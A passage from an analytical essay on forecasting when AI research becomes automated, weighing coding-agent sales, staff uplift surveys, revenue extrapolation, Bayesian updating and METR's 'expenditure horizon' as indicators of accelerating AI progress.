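which gives May 2028. The doubling time is hard to pin down. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, which implies that uplift minus one doubled every two months. At that rate, the wait would be under nine months. But the two surveys had different respondents and used different averages, and Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time partly out of deference to other researchers.

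A commenter on the AI Futures Project's update objected that a large uplift doesn't show that a company could do without its programmers. By Amdahl's law, engineers could reach an uplift of 20 while still doing 5% of their old work by hand. If that 5% were essential, a company that fired its engineers would finish nothing. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable guide to how much coding is left to automate.

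The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the method assumes

$$R = R_0 \times 10^{(E - E_0)/15}$$

where $R_0$ and $E_0$ are today's revenue and index score. The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading company would have when coding is fully automated. For example, suppose it earns $65 billion a year now and the guess is $1 trillion. The index would have to rise by about 18 points, which takes 14 months at the current 15 points a year. With a guess of $10 trillion, it would take a year longer.

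The AI Futures Project notes that this formula leaves out profit margins and the share of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. Revenue also can't keep growing at near its recent pace without transforming the economy. Even at threefold growth a year, You and Bye calculate, AI revenue would match today's world economy in about six years. The forecasters expected a slowdown and assumed that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year at the time.

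Kokotajlo found that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, because all three use the same projection of how fast AI will improve, and the same person guessed the inputs. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Their median dates for Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

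### What changed in November

METR's report on Anthropic moved these forecasts much more than sales had. In November, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is more demanding than Automated Coder because it requires a company to prefer its AI researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

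METR's report was the largest influence on the new forecast, and none of the methods the forecasters listed used revenue. The forecasters extrapolated from research judgement, staff reports of uplift and the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated. Their August model had included revenue, but even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November, so several years of sales figures had not led them to expect METR's result.

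Cotra argued that a naive extrapolation from the same report implies superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition. Suppose a company's research already goes twice as fast as it used to, and each additional year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the speed again. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after it three months and the one after that six weeks, so the speed would grow without limit within a year. If each year's worth of progress instead raises the speed by 10%, the company makes only slightly more than two years' worth in the next twelve months.

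The extrapolation also holds only if METR's estimates of the speedup and AI's share of it are roughly right, and if uplift keeps rising as improvements get harder to find. Sales figures can't show whether uplift is rising fast enough.

### Why some forecasters expect slower change

Several slower forecasts predate METR's report, so the forecasters may have changed their minds. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) treats programming and research judgement as a single skill, and says that rough estimates of uplift could narrow its range of dates more than time horizons can. In the spring, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Mowshowitz writes that Greenblatt had expected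 AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Lifland's August date was relatively late partly because Lifland distrusted forecasting models. An earlier model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone when Lifland's own forecast was 2030, and Lifland thought 2030 had held up better. Lifland also suspected that a shortage of training data would slow progress. Halstead worried that AI might improve faster at narrow technical work than at reasoning carefully and doing what people want, and that these weaknesses would eventually limit its usefulness. Both moved to earlier dates in November, but METR's findings don't rule out either problem in the future.

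Toner and colleagues describe two ways heavy automation might not lead to runaway progress. In one, AI does more and more of the research, but improvements become so hard to find that capabilities still level off. In the other, researchers keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so people remain essential even though progress could be very fast. Sales of coding agents could grow quickly in either case.

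The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave another reason in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra in Asterisk. He had seen no sign that more computing power alone could make agents reliable enough for jobs such as shopping, and thought this would take innovation. Models have improved a great deal since then, but when Epoch AI tested agents in the autumn, it still found serious mistakes in work they presented as finished.

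### Spending compared with programmers' wages

How close AI coding revenue is to the combined income of all programmers depends on how many programmers there are and what they earn. The figures in this table are assumptions. The last column uses Menlo Ventures' estimate that businesses spend $34 billion a year on AI coding tools.

| Programmers worldwide | Average yearly pay | Total pay | Spending on AI coding tools as a share |
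|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | $30,000 | $0.6 trillion | 5.7% |
| 30 million | $40,000 | $1.2 trillion | 2.8% |
| 40 million | $60,000 | $2.4 trillion | 1.4% |

Under the middle assumptions, spending would have to grow 35-fold to match programmers' pay. It would reach that level in about June 2028 if it kept growing 7.7-fold a year, Menlo's estimate for the past year, or at the end of 2029 if it tripled each year.

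Some companies are much closer to that point than others. *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the top 1% of companies spend $89,000 a year on AI per engineer, about 40% of what a senior engineer costs. The median company spends $137. *AI coding costs could top developer salaries by 2028* (Constantin, 2026) reports Gartner's forecast that the AI tools a developer uses will cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. Gartner attributes this to rising token use and a shift towards charging by consumption, so it expects companies to still employ the developers when AI spending passes their salaries.

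OpenAI's researchers may already be near that level. The median researcher uses $600 of tokens a day at list prices, or $150,000 over 250 working days. That is two thirds of the $224,000 that Tunguz gives for a senior engineer. Yet researchers still had to step in during many of the agents' longer tasks.

A share of spending differs from a share of work automated because agents and people charge different prices for the same job, and because agents do work that nobody did before. Let $s$ be spending on agents as a share of programmers' pay, $c$ the agents' cost for a job as a fraction of a programmer's, and $n$ the fraction of agents' work, valued at programmers' rates, that replaces work people used to do. The share of the old work that agents have taken over is then

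$$a = \frac{s \times n}{c}$$

With $s$ at 2.8%, suppose half of the agents' work replaces old work. Agents now do 1.4% of the old work if they cost as much as people, and 14% if they cost a tenth as much.

Setting $c$ to the cost of a successful run gives absurd results. Todd estimated in the spring that Claude products could do an hour's coding task for about $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. If every dollar bought that much, $34 billion would buy $3.4 trillion of programming, almost three times the total pay under the middle assumptions. Most spending must therefore go to harder jobs, failed attempts or work worth much less than it would cost to have a person do it.

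Some spending may produce almost nothing. Willison (2026) quotes an anonymous report in Axios that one company spent half a billion dollars in a month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. If true, this mistake would add $6 billion to an annual run rate based on that month.

Spending on agents that exceeded total pay would still be striking, because the sums would be enormous. But coding could become fully automated long before then if competition made agents cheap. Spending that is low relative to pay is therefore weak evidence that automation is far away, and spending that is high relative to pay is only moderate evidence that it is close.

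### An update by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change someone's belief. Let $A$ be the claim that AI is substantially speeding up AI research at a leading company, and let $S$ be a surge in sales of coding agents. Then

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(S \mid A)\,P(A) + P(S \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}$$

Here $P(S \mid A)$ is the probability of a surge if the claim is true. All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks the claim is 50% likely, and that a surge has a probability of 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. After seeing a surge, they should think the claim is

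$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 60\%$$

likely. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 1.5. The same surge would raise a belief of 10% to 14%, and a belief of 80% to 86%.

Sales of coding agents are likely to surge even if AI research isn't speeding up, because agents can become useful to banks, shops and hobbyists without being much help in designing a training run. Research could also speed up without a surge in sales, because a company may keep its best models to itself or use its chips for research instead of customers. Someone who thinks these cases are less common should use a larger likelihood ratio.

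It is easy to count the same surge several times, because Menlo's estimate, TickerTrends' estimates and Anthropic's filing all partly describe the same growth. Treating them as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and raise a belief from 50% to 77%.

The rule also requires people to lower their estimates when a surge fails to appear. With these numbers, the probability of no surge is 0.4 if research is accelerating and 0.6 if it isn't, so an estimate of 50% should fall to 40%. Someone who became more confident when Claude Code's sales rose in the spring should have become somewhat less confident when they flattened in the summer, other things being equal.

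Sales would be stronger evidence if they came with details that are hard to explain without faster research.

| Observation | Probability if research is accelerating | Probability if it isn't | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of coding agents surge | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Outside AI research teams buy far more agent work, and the cost per finished experiment falls | 0.5 | 0.2 | 71% |
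| A company turns away paying customers so that its own researchers can run more agents | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% |

The work of outside research teams is much closer to an AI company's own work than most customers' is, and their cost per finished experiment would show whether they were getting more for their money. A company that turns away customers gives up revenue because it thinks its own use is worth more. Turning away customers would be the strongest evidence in the table, and it would probably lower sales.

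Even a ratio of 1.5 may be too large for someone who has already read METR's report. Better models increase both sales and researchers' output, and METR has already examined the output more directly, so sales are not independent evidence. If they were, a person who was 90% confident after reading the report would become 93% confident. Sales should therefore raise that person's confidence by less than three percentage points.

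### Did sales lead or trail progress?

Over the past three years, sales have mostly risen after the measured pace of progress did, which suggests that they are not a good early signal of faster progress.

| Period | Sales | Measured progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grows 3.1-fold | Best score on Epoch AI's index begins rising about 90% faster in April |
| 2025 | Combined revenue grows 4.7-fold | Anthropic's internal scores begin rising about twice as fast around October |
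| January–April 2026 | Claude Code goes from about $1 billion to $10 billion a year | Anthropic's faster pace continues; OpenAI's pretraining loss begins falling faster |
| July–August 2026 | Claude Code is almost flat | Anthropic's faster pace continues |

Sales growth sped up the year after the 2024 acceleration, and Claude Code's surge came a few months after the change at Anthropic. Sales would be expected to lag, since customers can buy a model only after it exists. The typical delay is very uncertain, though, because there are only two accelerations to compare.

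Sales were still useful to outsiders, because Claude Code's surge was visible about six months before METR published its finding. Anthropic's own index provided another early sign. In the spring, Todd noted that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on that index. Todd considered both signs and still thought Anthropic had probably just caught up with its rivals or done an unusually large training run.

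Todd proposed watching whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing about tenfold a year or slowed towards OpenAI's rate of three- to fourfold. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, equivalent to 4.6-fold growth over a year, down from 35-fold at the second quarter's pace. On this test, the spring surge looked like Anthropic gaining market share, but METR found that its models were still improving about twice as fast as before.

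The summer flattening of Claude Code's sales is the clearest case of sales failing to reflect an acceleration in research. Anyone who had judged Anthropic's research by sales of its main coding product would have concluded that progress was slowing. The flattening may have been specific to Claude Code, since Codex was apparently growing quickly at the time. TickerTrends estimates that combined revenue from the two products rose by about 10% in the four weeks to 10 August, though the Codex figure is shaky.

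Google, by contrast, found no significant speedup in its AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code by October. If Google had bought that agent work from another company, the seller's revenue would have risen sharply without any measured acceleration at Google. One company's experience can't establish the 0.4 in the Bayesian example, but it is a good reason not to put that probability close to zero.

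*AI 2027* provides a broader check because it predicted many indicators at once. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project found that uplift was much further behind the scenario than other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped researchers at the start. Visible signs of AI's growth can therefore stay fairly close to a forecast while uplift, the estimate most relevant to recursive self-improvement, falls much further behind.

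### Revenue pays for computing power

Sales of coding agents can speed up AI progress by funding chips, even if a company's own researchers never use the agents. Revenue also attracts investment, which may let a company order chips before its sales cover the cost.

Suppose a company's yearly revenue rises by $10 billion. Serving the new customers takes $6 billion, and the company spends $2 billion of the remaining $4 billion on chips for research. Todd puts the price of renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $2 an hour, so $2 billion would rent roughly 114,000 of them for a year. This split is invented, but it illustrates how most of the new revenue may never reach research.

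Some revenue growth is also necessary just to keep progress at its current pace. AI companies' computing power has roughly tripled each year, while the price of computing power has historically fallen by about 30% a year. At those rates, a company that rents its chips would need to spend 2.1 times as much each year to keep tripling its computing power. Todd noted that prices instead rose by 30% in four months early in 2026. If prices were 30% higher after a year, the company would have to spend 3.9 times as much to triple its computing power. Surging demand for agents probably contributed to the price rise, so part of the revenue from sales just covers higher chip prices.

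Revenue growth is therefore useful in a forecast mainly for estimating how much computing power companies can afford. It is also evidence of uplift, but only to the limited extent in the Bayesian example. The distinction matters for recursive self-improvement because progress that depends on buying more chips slows when money or chips run short. Agents that make research more productive could keep speeding it up with the same chips, at least until experiments became a bottleneck.

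### Better indicators than sales

In July 2026, METR proposed a more direct measure called the "expenditure horizon". METR gives a person and an agent the same budget for improving a program, including the cost of experiments. Agents often make quick progress at first and then run out of ideas, while people keep finding improvements. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two have made equal progress, so the agent is better value only below that amount.

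METR estimated expenditure horizons for agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a model-training contest. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that reducing training time by 1% took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran agents on the problem six times, at a total cost of more than $10,000, and the estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but an agent with a $3,000 horizon matches only the human work needed to reduce training time by about 1.2%.

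Unlike sales figures, the expenditure horizon can show whether an agent stops finding improvements after the first few thousand dollars, but it covers only agents working alone on problems with a numerical score. METR warns that the result would be misleading if a developer had trained its model on the contest. An agent may also do worse if earlier agents have already found the easy improvements. If agents one day beat people at every budget, there would be no crossing point to measure, and AI research would be automated by many definitions.

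Toner and colleagues list other indicators, including benchmarks of research tasks, which can give early warning because models usually gain an ability before companies rely on it. The benchmarks they knew of covered engineering and running experiments but not choosing ideas or directing a research programme. Most of the best evidence about actual use is inside AI companies, including records of how they divide research spending, how often a person has to intervene, and how many improvements would earn an AI first authorship. These records lag behind capabilities, as sales do, but they cover AI research itself.

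The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Indicator | Cost | Openness | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of coding agents | Very low | Mostly public, often through estimates | Hard to fake, but sensitive to prices, accounting and token targets |
| Benchmarks of research tasks | Moderate | Public for released models | Easy, if developers train on similar tasks |
| Expenditure horizon | Thousands of dollars per problem | Open to anyone, on public problems | Moderate, because developers can train on the problem |
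| Staff estimates of uplift | Low | Private unless the company publishes them | Easy, and people overestimate even when honest |
| Division of research spending | Low for the company | Private | Moderate, because the company chooses the categories |
| Who proposed each improvement | High, because someone must review each case | Private | Moderate, unless an outsider checks |
| Gap between internal and released models | Low for the company | Mostly private | Moderate, because release dates depend on many things |

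Todd calls revenue the benchmark that is hardest to game. That is its main advantage over surveys and other benchmarks, although Epoch AI warns that individual revenue figures are not completely reliable and that companies sometimes make false claims. Even if it is hard to game, revenue could still measure the wrong thing. Outsiders would probably learn more from repeating the expenditure horizon measurement on several public problems than from another estimate of Claude Code's revenue. The most useful private record may be one of who proposed each improvement.

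Forecasters may disagree even when they have good indicators. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect fast progress tend to see each obstacle as temporary, while people who expect slow progress tend to see each success as limited to easy tasks. Forecasters can reduce this problem by naming in advance what would change their minds. Narayanan did so in 2025, saying that an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding would be very convincing, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell.
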